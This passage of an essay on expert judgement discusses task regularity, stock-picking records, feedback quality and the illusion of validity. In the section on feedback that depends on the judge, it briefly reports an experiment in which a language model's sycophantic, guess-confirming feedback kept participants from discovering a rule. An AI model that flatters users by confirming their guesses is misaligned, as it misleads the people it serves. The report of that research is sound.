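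### Shanteau's professions

The psychologist James Shanteau approached the question by comparing professions. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that earlier research had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. Decision researchers had mainly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found them wanting. Cognitive psychologists had mainly studied fields with stable subject matter, such as physics, and came away impressed. Kahneman and Klein report how he sorted the professions:

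| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good in some tasks, poor in others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

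Shanteau then looked for task features that separated the two groups. The experts who did well tended to judge things rather than behaviour, and what they judged did not change while they examined it. Their problems were more predictable than those of the experts who did poorly, and similar cases came up repeatedly. They also received feedback, and they could break a problem into parts and analyse it objectively, often with decision aids.

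These features tend to occur together, so a list of 21 professions cannot show which of them matters most. A grain inspector, for example, has stable material, repeated tasks and objective tests. Static material cannot be essential, though, because test pilots are on the good list and their situation changes by the second. Fires also change quickly, and Kahneman and Klein consider firefighting a fairly high-validity environment. They keep predictability, experience and feedback from Shanteau's list as conditions, but mention static material only as a favourable feature he added.

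The lists may also partly reflect how researchers measured success. If they compare a physicist with students and a clinical psychologist with a formula, the physicist has the easier test. A profession is also a rather broad unit for measuring regularity, since weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. The lens model allows a finer measurement because each value of Re applies to a particular task and set of cues.

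### Regular but uncertain

Regularity, in Kahneman and Klein's sense, does not require certainty. They class poker as a high-validity environment because the best moves reliably improve a player's chances, even though a good player often loses a hand.

Suppose a player is equally likely to hold a good hand, which wins 60% of the time, or a poor one, which wins 40%. Although these odds never change, the correlation between the quality of the hand and the result of a single round is only 0.2, because luck decides so many rounds. If the player instead plays a series of a hundred hands, either all good or all poor, the correlation between their quality and the number of wins is about 0.9.

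Re therefore depends on what the researcher counts as an outcome, and a low value for single cases does not prove that there is nothing to learn. Re measures how strong a relation is, while Kahneman and Klein's definition concerns whether it is stable. Someone who plays thousands of hands and sees each result within minutes may be able to learn a weak but stable relation, but a manager who appoints one chief executive every ten years could never learn a relation of the same strength from experience.

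Kahneman and Klein do not always distinguish strength from stability. They call detecting bad loans a low-validity task because few borrowers default, but the relation between a borrower's circumstances and default might be as stable as the odds in poker. They also describe warfare, like poker, as both highly valid and uncertain. The warfare example is harder to accept, because no general fights the same battle repeatedly and no one can calculate the odds afterwards.

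### Whether the account is circular

If we call warfare a valid environment because some generals are good at it, we cannot then use that validity to explain their skill. The whole account is open to the same objection wherever people infer an environment's validity from how well experts do in it.

Kahneman and Klein come close to judging an environment's regularity by how well its experts perform when they discuss political forecasting. They admit that validity can be hard to determine, and that no one could be sure of the result when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began his long study of political and economic forecasts. The experts' long-term political forecasts turned out to be no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. From the consistency of this failure, Kahneman and Klein conclude that the environment made the task impossible. But experts would also fail in a regular environment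 if they had no chance to learn its regularities.

They also have an argument that does not depend on the experts' record. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Tiny events that no one could have observed in time can have enormous consequences. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of large historical developments decades ahead, but a weaker reason to doubt a forecast of whether a government will survive the next two years.

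Validity is defined only in terms of cues and later events, so the definition itself is not circular. Researchers can test an environment's validity without consulting any expert by recording cues and outcomes, fitting a formula and trying it on new cases. If the formula predicts better than chance, the environment contains at least that much regularity.

Such a test can also show that experts have missed something. Kahneman and Klein cite Michael Lewis's 2003 book on baseball, in which scouts and managers overlooked important variables and put too much weight on a player's appearance. If validity just meant expert success, there could be no valid cues that experts ignored. But the case is also awkward for Kahneman and Klein's account, because they say the scouts had ample opportunity to acquire skill, and they expect talented people to acquire it when the cues are valid and the feedback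 is good. The scouts' feedback may well have been poor, since a young player's career takes years to unfold, but someone would have to examine the feedback itself to show this. Inferring poor feedback from the scouts' failure would make the feedback condition circular, just as defining validity by expert success would make the validity condition circular.

A formula's accuracy also gives only a lower limit on how regular the environment is. If the formula fails, the environment may be irregular, or the researchers may have recorded the wrong cues. A formula built from the medical literature would have missed some of the signs that the neonatal nurses relied on. Across the lens studies, Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.13 when judges had to find the cues themselves and 0.03 when researchers supplied them, which suggests that judges who found their own cues used information missing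 from the researchers' models. When a formula may be missing cues, an expert's accuracy over too many cases for luck to explain is good evidence that valid cues exist. But we would have to identify those cues before using them to explain the accuracy.

Without measurements, one can still judge how regular an environment is by reasoning about causes. Kahneman and Klein do this for burning buildings, which should give early signs of collapse, and for share prices, which should already reflect public information. Neither argument relies on how well commanders or traders perform. The argument about buildings is persuasive, but it does not establish how reliable the signs are or how long before the collapse they appear. For newborn infections, researchers could use blood tests to measure both the reliability and the timing of early signs.

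For nearly unique events, such as a war or an unusual merger, there are too few similar cases to fit a formula, and specialists often disagree about the causes. The experts' own record may then be the only evidence of the environment's validity, so it would be circular to use that validity to explain their record.

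## Stock picking: confident judgement with little to learn from

Predicting individual share prices is the opposite case to firefighting. Kahneman and Klein describe it as, to a good approximation, a "zero-validity environment", in which experience offers nothing useful to learn. They base their argument on how markets work, so investors' records can be used to test it independently.

### Why competition removes the cues

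Suppose a share trades at $100, and anyone who reads the company's accounts can tell that it will be worth $110 in a month. Readers of the accounts will keep buying until the price is close to $110. The accounts still describe the company correctly, but they no longer predict a rise. An investor's cue loses its value as others learn it, whereas a fire commander can rely on the same sign of a weak floor for thirty years, however many other commanders know it.

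An analyst can therefore understand a company very well and still be unable to tell whether its shares are cheap. To profit, she has to know something that the people she trades with do not. Kahneman once asked a senior investment manager who bought the shares he sold. The manager waved towards the window, which Kahneman took to mean that the buyer was someone much like the manager. If the buyer and seller have the same information, it is hard to see why one thinks the price too low and the other too high.

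Investors also cannot all beat the market. Together they own it, so their average return before costs is the market's return, and one investor can beat it only if another falls behind. The economist John Cochrane calls this the average investor theorem in a poll published as the Kent Clark Center's *Stock Market Investing*.

But competition cannot reduce validity to zero. If prices already reflected all available information, research would earn nothing, and nobody would do the research that puts information into prices. Some reward must therefore remain for people who research more thoroughly or act sooner. *Financial Forecasting in the Lab and the Field* (Bao, Corgnet and colleagues, 2022) also points to many studies in which investors' psychological biases left prices inefficient.

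### How luck produces a winning record

Imagine 1,000 fund managers with no skill at all, each of whom has an even chance of beating the market in any year. On average, this many will have beaten it every year so far:

| After year | Managers with an unbroken record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 250 |
| 3 | 125 |
| 4 | about 62 |
| 5 | about 31 |

About 156 more will have won in four of the five years. An investor who meets one of the 31 sees five successes in a row and hears a sensible reason for each. The manager sees the same record, and Kahneman and Klein expect people who succeed by chance to develop an illusion of skill.

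Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 managers are skilled and have a 60% chance of beating the market each year. About 8 of them will have perfect records after five years, along with about 28 of the 900 unskilled managers. A perfect record therefore raises the probability that a manager is skilled from 10% to about 22%, but luck is still the more likely explanation. Skilled managers have the same difficulty judging themselves, because at one result a year they would need roughly a century to clearly distinguish a 60% success rate from an even chance.

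### What the records show

A firm that advised very wealthy clients gave Kahneman eight years of results for some 25 advisers, and he used them to test for skill. The firm based the advisers' bonuses mainly on these results. If some advisers were more skilled than others, they should have tended to rank high year after year. He correlated the rankings for every pair of years, and the 28 correlations averaged 0.01.

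This rules out large, lasting differences between the advisers but not small ones, because with 25 people and eight years, chance alone could easily shift the average by 0.04 in either direction. In the earlier poker example, where the odds were perfectly stable, the results of two rounds played with equally good hands would also have a correlation of only 0.04. The test also couldn't detect a skill that all 25 advisers had equally.

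Index publishers apply a similar test to thousands of funds. ETF Trends reports that of the US equity funds in the top quarter of their category in 2021, 0.46% stayed there through December 2025. Luck alone would produce almost the same result, since a fund with a one-in-four chance each year would stay for four more years 0.39% of the time. Even a modest advantage, such as a 35% chance each year, would have raised the figure to 1.5%. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) adds that no fund investing in medium-sized companies kept its place. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because on average fewer than one in a hundred such funds would stay by luck.

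Most active funds, whose managers choose the shares, also earn less than the market index. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S.* found that 79% of those investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, and 67% did so in the first half of 2026. The half-year figure may not last, since S&P Dow Jones Indices had reported 54% at the middle of 2025. Among large-company funds, 5% of growth funds, 10.5% of blended funds and 25.5% of value funds survived and beat their index-tracking rivals over the ten years to mid-2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive*.

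Fees explain only part of this. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 67% of institutional accounts invested in large companies trailed the index before fees.

A randomly picked stock also usually loses to the index, so these percentages do not show that managers pick worse than chance. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Stock-picking is fun. But the odds of winning are dismal* (2025), the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder puts the odds of a randomly selected stock beating the market over ten years at less than one in three. A few enormous winners raise the market's return above that of most stocks. A manager who picks a few stocks at random will therefore usually trail the index.

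Eugene Fama and Kenneth French dealt with this problem in 2010 by simulating what luck alone would produce. They took the returns of US share funds from 1984 to 2006, removed each fund's average advantage or disadvantage against a benchmark, and drew months at random to create thousands of histories in which nobody had skill. They compared the best and worst real funds with the best and worst simulated ones. Few real funds did well enough to suggest that their managers had enough skill to cover their costs. When Fama and French added the fees back, both unusually good and bad managers appeared at the extremes.

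An earlier study by Kosowski and others also used simulation but was more favourable to the managers. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as finding that a sizable minority of funds persistently beat the market even after costs. Fama and French drew the same months for every fund, which preserves the tendency of funds to rise and fall together. The earlier study mainly simulated each fund separately, which may explain some of the disagreement.

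### How sure investors are

People can avoid overconfidence even in an unpredictable market. A person who always gave themselves a 50% chance of picking the better of two shares would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about either company. Showing that investors are overconfident therefore requires evidence of how confident they are, as well as evidence that the market is unpredictable.

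In 2004 the psychologists Törngren and Montgomery published an experiment in which people chose which of two well-known shares would do better over the next month and said how likely they were to be right. The professionals, who included portfolio managers, analysts and brokers, were right about 40% of the time and expected to be right about two thirds of the time. The laypeople, who were students, were right about half the time and expected a little under 60%. Both groups were overconfident, the professionals much more so. We should be cautious about concluding that expertise made the choices worse, because professionals who rely on the same signals can all be wrong in the same month if those signals are misleading.

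In a much larger study published in 2013, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the return on the S&P 500 from finance executives over ten years. Each executive gave a range that they thought had a one-in-ten chance of being too high and a one-in-ten chance of being too low. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but these did so only 36% of the time. The ranges were far too narrow, although Bao and colleagues note that the executives' central forecasts were unbiased on average.

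This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone surveyed in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and one crash could make hundreds of intervals miss at once. But the intervals remained too narrow over the years of the survey, so a single bad year cannot be the whole explanation. The form of the question probably matters too. *On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders* describes an experiment in which traders at a large bank were overconfident when they gave intervals but underconfident when they estimated probabilities.

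Forecasts of the wider economy show why calibration and sensitivity should be treated separately. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a study of 16,559 professional forecasts made since 1968, in which average confidence was 53% but only 23% proved correct. When the forecasters were completely certain, they were right about two thirds of the time. This is terrible calibration, since they should have been right every time. But these forecasts were still right much more often than average, so a listener who heavily discounted every claim could have learned something from how sure the forecasters were.

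The advisers in Kahneman's study illustrate the more general kind of confidence, a belief in one's own ability. Over dinner he asked the firm's executives to guess the correlation between years. They guessed that it was low, but nobody expected zero. They didn't dispute the result, and neither did the advisers the next morning. Kahneman was sure that the firm carried on as before. One executive told him that he had done a lot for the firm and that "no one can take that away from me". An evening and a seminar are weak evidence of what people believed afterwards, but the executive's remark suggests that a statistical result about the whole group didn't change his view of his own record.

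### Evidence of skill

Many private investors lose consistently, which would be as hard as winning consistently if share prices were completely unpredictable. In research that Kahneman describes, Terry Odean examined 10,000 brokerage accounts over seven years and found cases where the owner sold one share and soon bought another. Over the following year, the shares they sold did better than those they bought by an average of 3.3 percentage points, before trading costs. The other party to these trades was often a professional, so there was something to learn, at least about the mistakes of amateurs.

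In 2015, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argued that the usual measure of skill, percentage returns, conceals it, because investors give successful managers more money until their advantage disappears. Suppose a manager with a $50 million fund beats the market by 4% before fees, or $2 million a year. Investors add money until the fund reaches $1 billion. She can't find enough bargains for that much money, and her advantage falls to 0.5%. She now extracts $5 million a year from the market, but if her fee is also 0.5%, her investors earn only the market return, and she would drop in a ranking by returns.

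Berk and van Binsbergen therefore multiplied each fund's advantage before fees by its size. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between managers lasted for up to ten years. More than half of the funds lost money on this measure, but the better managers controlled more of the capital. This evidence is a serious objection to the claim that nobody has skill because returns don't persist. It doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a manager's next pick, because it covers the total over many picks, and even a real advantage may be a small fraction of a percent.

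Professionals may also be better at some financial forecasts than at others. Bao and colleagues compared certified Japanese analysts with students at an elite university. The analysts did no better overall in three laboratory tasks with random or unlabelled price series, but they were more accurate at forecasting the Nikkei index three to four weeks ahead. For that task they could use their knowledge of the Japanese economy, and some had paid data services. Only 1.6% of the invited analysts signed up, and outperforming students is easier than making money against other professionals.

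In *The contested significance of financial expertise in predicting short- and long-term risk*, Jansson had professionals, private shareholders and students predict stock indices three months and two years ahead, in two rounds with 342 and 298 participants. The professionals were generally no better at predicting returns, but people with more financial expertise predicted risk more accurately. Competition among traders leads us to expect this. Traders who foresee a rise will buy until prices have already risen, but traders who foresee wide price swings have no similar reason to trade in a way that removes them.

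### Why managers buy better than they sell

The most detailed evidence of skill comes from Akepanidtaworn and colleagues, who had the daily holdings and trades of 783 institutional portfolios from 2000 to 2016. The portfolios averaged about $573 million, and the data covered 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales. With daily records, the researchers could compare each decision with a random alternative open to the same manager on the same day. For a sale, the alternative was selling another share in the portfolio that the manager had not traded that day.

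The managers' purchases beat both the benchmark and random purchases of shares they already held, by more than one percentage point a year. Their sales did worse than random sales, by about 0.8 percentage points a year in the researchers' preferred estimate. The managers therefore showed skill only in buying, although buying and selling require nearly the same forecast. The portfolios came from the database of Inalytics, the company where one of the researchers works, and may not be typical of the industry. That would limit how far the skill in buying generalises, but it could hardly explain why the same managers sold so badly.

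Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think the managers focused on buying. In interviews, managers said they were mainly looking for the next great idea and saw selling as a way to raise cash for it. They were over 50% more likely to sell the best and worst performers in the portfolio than shares with middling returns, but showed no similar pattern when buying. Among the extreme performers, they tended to sell those they had never built into a large position. These neglected holdings accounted for much of the loss.

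The researchers tested this explanation on days when companies announced their earnings. An announcement makes a manager think about a share she already owns, so if inattention is the problem, she should sell better on those days. Sales on announcement days did better than sales on other days by more than 1.5 percentage points a year, and they beat random selling. Purchases were no better than on other days, which counts against the idea that the announcements simply supplied useful news, because that should have helped buyers too.

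Differences in feedback may explain why the poor selling continued. A manager can watch a share she bought rise or fall in her portfolio, but she will learn that a sale was a mistake only if she keeps following the sold share's price and compares it with what she kept. One manager reported deleting the name of every share after selling it. The managers had learned something about judging a sale, because they sold well on announcement days, so the missing feedback more probably kept them from noticing what their usual method of selling cost them.

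These results make "zero validity" too strong a description of professional investing. The managers' purchases had some valid basis, and the opportunity to learn, Kahneman and Klein's second condition, seems to have made a difference even where their first condition is barely met. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues did not measure the managers' confidence, so their results don't show whether managers were more confident in the purchases that worked.

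### Long-range political forecasts

Tetlock's study of political forecasting, Kahneman and Klein's other example of near-zero validity, did examine accuracy and confidence together. It covered 284 experts and 82,361 predictions, according to Scientific American. The experts did poorly overall, as described earlier, but Bao and colleagues point out that Tetlock and Kahneman both later accepted that some people, known as superforecasters, consistently outperform their peers. Superforecasters mostly succeed at predicting events within about a year, so the case against forecasts decades ahead largely stands.

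In the original study, Tetlock called experts who knew a little about many things foxes, and those who applied one big idea to everything hedgehogs. The foxes were more accurate. The hedgehogs were impatient with people who disagreed and expressed considerable confidence in their forecasting ability, so anyone choosing the most self-assured expert would have tended to pick one of the less accurate ones.

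## What feedback must be like, and how it misleads

Even in a regular environment, experts can learn only from the results they see. A fund manager who stops following a share after selling it never finds out what the sale cost her. Kahneman and Klein ask for feedback that is rapid and unequivocal. Research on learning from experience suggests that feedback should also cover the options the expert rejected as well as those she chose, and be independent of her actions, so that she does not bring about the outcome she predicted.

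### Speed and clarity

Delay makes it hard to connect a result with the judgement that led to it. Klein and Baxter (2006), in *Cognitive Transformation Theory*, give leadership as an example. Suppose a manager reorganises a department in January and several people resign in October. By then a competitor has opened nearby and the company has frozen pay. She has to work out which of these drove people away and may easily draw the wrong lesson.

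Delay can also leave professionals with good feedback on only part of their work. Kahneman and Klein point out that intelligence analysts and finance professionals may get ample feedback on their short-term judgements, but only delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. An analyst who predicts that troops will cross a border finds out within days whether he was right. If he also predicts the country's politics in ten years' time, nobody may ever check. His success with troop movements can make him just as confident in his political forecast.

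Feedback is unclear when the result depends on much besides the judgement. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets no one may conclude that it was safe. Decision theorists therefore advise people to evaluate a decision by how they made it. Einhorn and Hogarth explain in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) that this is hard because results are visible and often unambiguous, whereas evaluating the process requires a good understanding of the task. They also cite the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, who observed that people outside the classroom and laboratory often do not know there is anything to learn.

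Even an obvious failure seldom shows a learner what to change, and people can explain failures away. Klein and Baxter call the arguments people use to do this "knowledge shields", a term from research by Feltovich and colleagues on how paediatric cardiologists discounted inconvenient data. Klein and Baxter believe these shields grow stronger with expertise, because someone who understands a field well can find more faults in awkward evidence. If so, experts need clearer feedback than novices do. But the research Klein and Baxter cite is stronger evidence that people explain data away than that they do so more as they gain expertise. In one of their sources, both scientists and science students deflected data that contradicted their beliefs.

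### Feedback that depends on the judge

An employer sees how the people she hired perform, but not how those she turned down would have performed. This is selective feedback, in which the decision itself determines which judgements can be checked. Clinicians who never hear what became of a patient have a similar gap in their feedback, as does a supervisor who takes over from a robot before it can succeed or fail.

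People can also make their feedback incomplete by seeking only evidence that fits what they already believe. In an experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a rule with feedback from a language model. Feedback that favoured their own guesses made them less likely to discover the rule. Between the first and third rounds, their confidence changed as follows:

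| Feedback | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Confirming the participant's guess | +9.5 |
| The model's ordinary behaviour | +5.4 |
| Disconfirming the participant's guess | −15.8 |
| Random sequences | −56.8 |

The difference between the confirming feedback and the model's ordinary behaviour was small enough to be due to chance. Participants who received random sequences became far less sure than those whose guesses shaped the feedback. Losing confidence does not harm someone whose guess is wrong.

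Feedback can be complete and still mislead if the judge influences the outcome. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell the best-known example, from the medical writer Lewis Thomas, in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*. In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became famous for diagnosing typhoid fever early. He believed the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before making his prediction. His predictions always came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

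The physician had plenty of clear feedback. Every prediction proved right, so if he felt certain each time, he was perfectly calibrated. A researcher who correlated his judgements with the outcomes would have found him extremely accurate. To expose the mistake, someone would have had to compare his patients with similar patients he had not touched, or had touched only with clean hands.

Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip generously and gives them better service. Suppose every customer tips 20% after good service and 10% after poor service. The waiter's predictions will always come true, although he knows nothing about the customers. He could test his judgment by giving poor service to some customers he expects to be generous and good service to some of the others. But if his judgment is sound, the test will cost him tips, so he may choose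 not to run it.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

Hogarth introduced the terms *kind* and *wicked* in 2001. In a kind learning environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes to the judgements or actions that should have produced them. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer later restated the distinction by comparing the setting where a person learns with the target setting where she applies what she learned. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error.

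They distinguish six cases, which they illustrate with a manager who selects job candidates by their test scores:

| Case | Learning and target settings | The manager's situation |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | Match exactly | The test predicts performance perfectly |
| B (kind) | Match apart from random error | The test predicts performance imperfectly |
| C (wicked) | Learning omits part of the target | She never sees how low scorers would perform, because she does not hire them |
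| D (wicked) | Learning includes cases that the target no longer contains | The best candidates have stopped applying, and she does not know it |
| E (wicked) | Overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | The people she hires get excellent mentors, who improve their performance |
| F (wicked) | Have nothing in common | She judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance |

More experience helps with random error but may not help with a systematic mismatch. In case B, the manager can estimate the test's value more precisely with every person she hires. In case C, she could hire a thousand more high scorers and still know nothing about low scorers. Case C also includes mismatches the judge didn't cause, such as when firefighters face a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage.

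Several familiar biases fit the scheme. Mutual fund companies drop their worst funds, so an investor who looks only at the surviving funds overestimates past returns. A manager notices when an employee falls short of a target but seldom learns how much more the employees who met their targets could have done. In the "hot stove" effect, a manager tries a new process, gets a bad result and never tries it again. If the result was bad luck, she will not find out. If good luck had made a poor process look good, she would have kept using it and probably discovered the mistake.

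According to Hogarth and colleagues, people usually assume the two settings match. This is the simplest assumption, and even someone who knows that cases are missing may not know how to correct for them. In *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, Hogarth and Soyer (2016) add that people learn much of what they know without being aware of it, so they rarely examine the conditions under which they acquired a belief.

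The framework makes it easier to ask what is missing from an expert's experience, but it combines problems that Kahneman and Klein treat separately. Case F is mainly a problem of validity. If the manager saw how every applicant performed, she could discover that appearance does not predict performance. Cases A and B also differ in validity, since the feedback may be equally good in both.

Hogarth and colleagues' claim that a kind environment is necessary for accurate judgement seems too strong. They acknowledge that predictions in a very noisy case B could be worse than in some wicked environments. A manager who has seen only high scorers may also predict correctly how low scorers would perform, if the same relation between scores and performance happens to hold for everyone, though she can't learn from experience whether it does.

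One practical suggestion is to create kind environments deliberately. In a 2011 study, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a series of simulated outcomes before answering probability questions that most people get wrong. The participants answered quite accurately and were confident in their answers. This suggests that good feedback can produce both accuracy and confidence, but it does not show that the participants were less confident when they were wrong.

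### How a judge without skill becomes confident

Hiring often combines selective feedback with a self-fulfilling effect. In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth published a formal model of such tasks to explain why people have great confidence in fallible judgement. It includes four variables that affect the results a judge sees:

- The *base rate* is the share of all candidates who would succeed anyway.
- The *selection ratio* is the share of candidates whom the judge accepts.
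- The *validity of the judgement* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the candidates' later performance. It corresponds to accuracy, *r*, in the lens model.
- The *treatment effect* is the improvement that comes from selection itself, for example through extra training.

Suppose 60 of 100 candidates would succeed without extra training. A judge with no skill selects 20, of whom 12 on average would succeed without it. The training helps 4 of the other 8 succeed, so the judge sees 16 successes, or 80%. She never learns how the 80 candidates she rejected would have done. Of these, 48 would have succeeded without the training, and it would have helped about half of the other 32, so their success rate would also have been about 80%.

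In this simple version, the success rate that the judge sees is

p + t(1 − p)

where p is the share of selected candidates who would succeed anyway and t is the share of the others whom training rescues. For a judge with no skill, p is just the base rate, so the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Other invented judges, all selecting 20 of the same 100 candidates, see similar results:

| Judge | Would succeed anyway | Rescued by training | Success rate seen |
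|---|---|---|---|
| No skill, no training | 12 | 0 | 60% |
| No skill, with training | 12 | 4 | 80% |
| Slight skill, with training | 14 | 3 | 85% |
| Worse than chance, with training | 10 | 5 | 75% |
| Considerable skill, no training | 16 | 0 | 80% |

The judge with slight skill considers 50 candidates promising. Of these, 35 would succeed anyway, compared with 25 of the other 50, which gives her judgements a validity of about 0.2. She sees only one more success per 20 candidates than the judge with no skill, and luck can easily make a larger difference.

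Her results also depend on how many people she selects. If she takes 20 candidates from the promising group, 70% of them would succeed without training. If she has to take 80, she must include 30 from the other group, and the figure drops to 62.5%. Selecting fewer people therefore makes a slightly skilled judge look better, but it also means she doesn't see how more of the candidates who could prove her wrong would have done.

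Unskilled judges can have a high success rate only if the base rate is high or the treatment has a strong effect. If only 10 of the 100 candidates would succeed and there were no training, an unskilled judge would see about 2 successes in 20 and have good reason to doubt herself.

In the original example, the judge who predicts that 80% of her recruits will succeed is perfectly calibrated about them. She is overconfident if she concludes from their success that she can tell good candidates from bad ones. She may also be quite sure that the people she rejected would have failed, although most of them would have succeeded.

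More experience can strengthen this belief. In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, confidence depends on the frequency and importance of positive and negative feedback. They cite experiments by the psychologist William Estes in which people who saw simulated opinion polls remembered outcomes as frequencies rather than probabilities. After ten years of selecting 20 people a year, our judge will have seen about 160 successes. If she is impressed by the number of successes, she may become surer every year, even though her success rate and skill haven't changed.

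Einhorn and Hogarth found that the model produces lasting overconfidence in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions. This shows that it can happen, but not how often it does. A judge who knew that most candidates would succeed anyway, and that training helped the rest, could allow for both. But to test her own skill, she would need to accept some of the candidates she wanted to reject and train everyone equally. Like the waiter, she would have to risk worse results to do this.

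### Whether instructors should supply immediate feedback

Three years before Klein and Kahneman called for rapid feedback, Klein and Baxter warned that rapid feedback from instructors may do harm. They argued that it speeds up learning during a course but can hinder transfer, the use of a skill outside training. Students who can rely on an instructor do not practise looking for feedback, and they may overlook signs in the task they could have learned from. When the course ends, they are unprepared to find and interpret their own feedback.

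Klein and Baxter report no experiment of their own. For this claim they cite only a 1997 article by Schmidt and Wulf on continuous feedback given while the learner is still performing the task, which is different from promptly telling someone whether a finished judgement was right. Klein and Baxter also recommend that instructors give immediate feedback on how students are thinking, because the outcome alone seldom shows what to do differently. Their warning therefore doesn't apply to all rapid feedback.

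Research on movement skills provides stronger evidence. In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, Schmidt and Shapiro describe six experiments. In some of them, learners received their results after only some of their attempts, or in a summary after a whole set. They did worse in training than learners who received a result after every attempt, but better on a later test without feedback. Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that learners come to rely too much on frequent feedback and fail to learn features of the task that they will need once the feedback stops.

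The result may not hold for complex skills. *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* reports the opposite from experiments with slalom movements on a ski simulator, although the feedback experiment had only 27 participants, divided into groups. A nurse's assessment of an infant differs from both kinds of movement task. Remembering a practised movement also differs from applying a skill to new cases, so these experiments provide little direct evidence about the transfer that concerned Klein and Baxter.

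Their warning is compatible with the 2009 conditions, which do not require an instructor. A fire commander can see within minutes whether the water is working, and he can still see this at every fire after his training, when the instructor's comments have stopped. An expert may need both rapid feedback from the work itself and practice in looking for it.

Schmidt and Shapiro also studied how people learn to detect their own errors, as a possible explanation of their results. A student who hears the answer immediately has little need to consider whether she was wrong. If she has to wait, she can first decide how confident she is and then compare this with the result, so she might practise self-assessment as well as the task. She may not do so, however, since delay by itself does not make a student assess her own work.

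### Whether feedback corrects confidence

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), more than 90 novice counsellors practised with patients simulated by a language model, and some, chosen at random, also received AI feedback. The counsellors' belief in their own abilities rose modestly overall, with no significant difference between those who received feedback and those who only practised. Their ability to assess their own skill remained mixed. The experiment could have missed a small effect of feedback, but practice alone may be enough to make people feel more capable.

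Direct experience of success and failure can also have only a brief effect on confidence. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants reported their confidence before, during and after a task with several levels of difficulty. When their performance declined, they became less confident, then tried harder, did better and regained their confidence. By the end, those who had continued to the higher levels were as confident of succeeding there as they had been before the task, whatever their ability. They had used their results to adjust their confidence from one stage to the next without learning to judge their ability more accurately.

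## Where the feeling of confidence comes from

Feedback can correct people's confidence only if it changes what that confidence comes from, and psychologists have defended three views of its source. One is that people feel sure because similar judgements have usually proved right, in which case a good record of how those judgements turned out should make their confidence more accurate. Another is that they feel sure because the evidence fits together, in which case they may feel just as sure after many failures. The third is that confidence depends on how far the considerations that come to mind agree with one another.

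### Coherent evidence and the illusion of validity

In the mid-1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in a psychological research unit of the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. Kahneman and Klein write that he had a powerful sense of getting to know each candidate and felt he could predict how well they would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had negligible validity. The statistics did not weaken his conviction that he understood each new candidate, and he called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

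Kahneman and Tversky (1972) later argued in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people predict whichever outcome best matches their impression of a case, and feel confident to the extent that it matches better than the alternatives. Consistent evidence produces a clear impression and therefore high confidence. For example, people are surer that a student will average a B after seeing two Bs than after seeing an A and a C. Under the usual statistical model of prediction, both pairs allow equally accurate forecasts.

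Consistency can even be a bad sign. Suppose two aptitude tests each have a correlation of 0.4 with later performance. The best combination of the two then has an accuracy of

0.4 × √(2 / (1 + c))

where c is the correlation between the tests.

| Correlation between the tests | Accuracy of the best combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 |

When two tests of a candidate almost always agree, the second adds little to the first, but the matching scores make the judge more confident. In several studies, Kahneman and Tversky kept the validity of each score constant and varied the correlation between the scores. Participants were always more confident when the correlation was high, even though the information was less useful. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman advised executives about the same mistake, saying he would ask whether their information comes from several sources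 or from one source repeated in different ways.

People who know their predictions are often wrong are only a little less confident in them. In another experiment, students read brief personality sketches of ninth-grade boys and predicted which of nine subjects each was now studying in graduate school. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that students like them got about 55% of such predictions right, and told the other group about 27%. On average, the first group gave their top choices a 70% chance of being correct. The second group gave theirs 56%, about twice the accuracy they had been told to expect.

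Experienced officers on an Israeli selection board made a similar mistake. They knew their predictions correlated with results at officer school at only about 0.2 to 0.4. At 0.3, candidates who impress the officers one standard deviation more than average should finish only 0.3 standard deviations above average, on average, so the officers should rarely have predicted a top grade. But in more than 200 cases, they predicted the two highest grades exactly as often as candidates earned them. This shows that they took their impressions at face value, but Kahneman and Tversky do not report how sure the officers felt.

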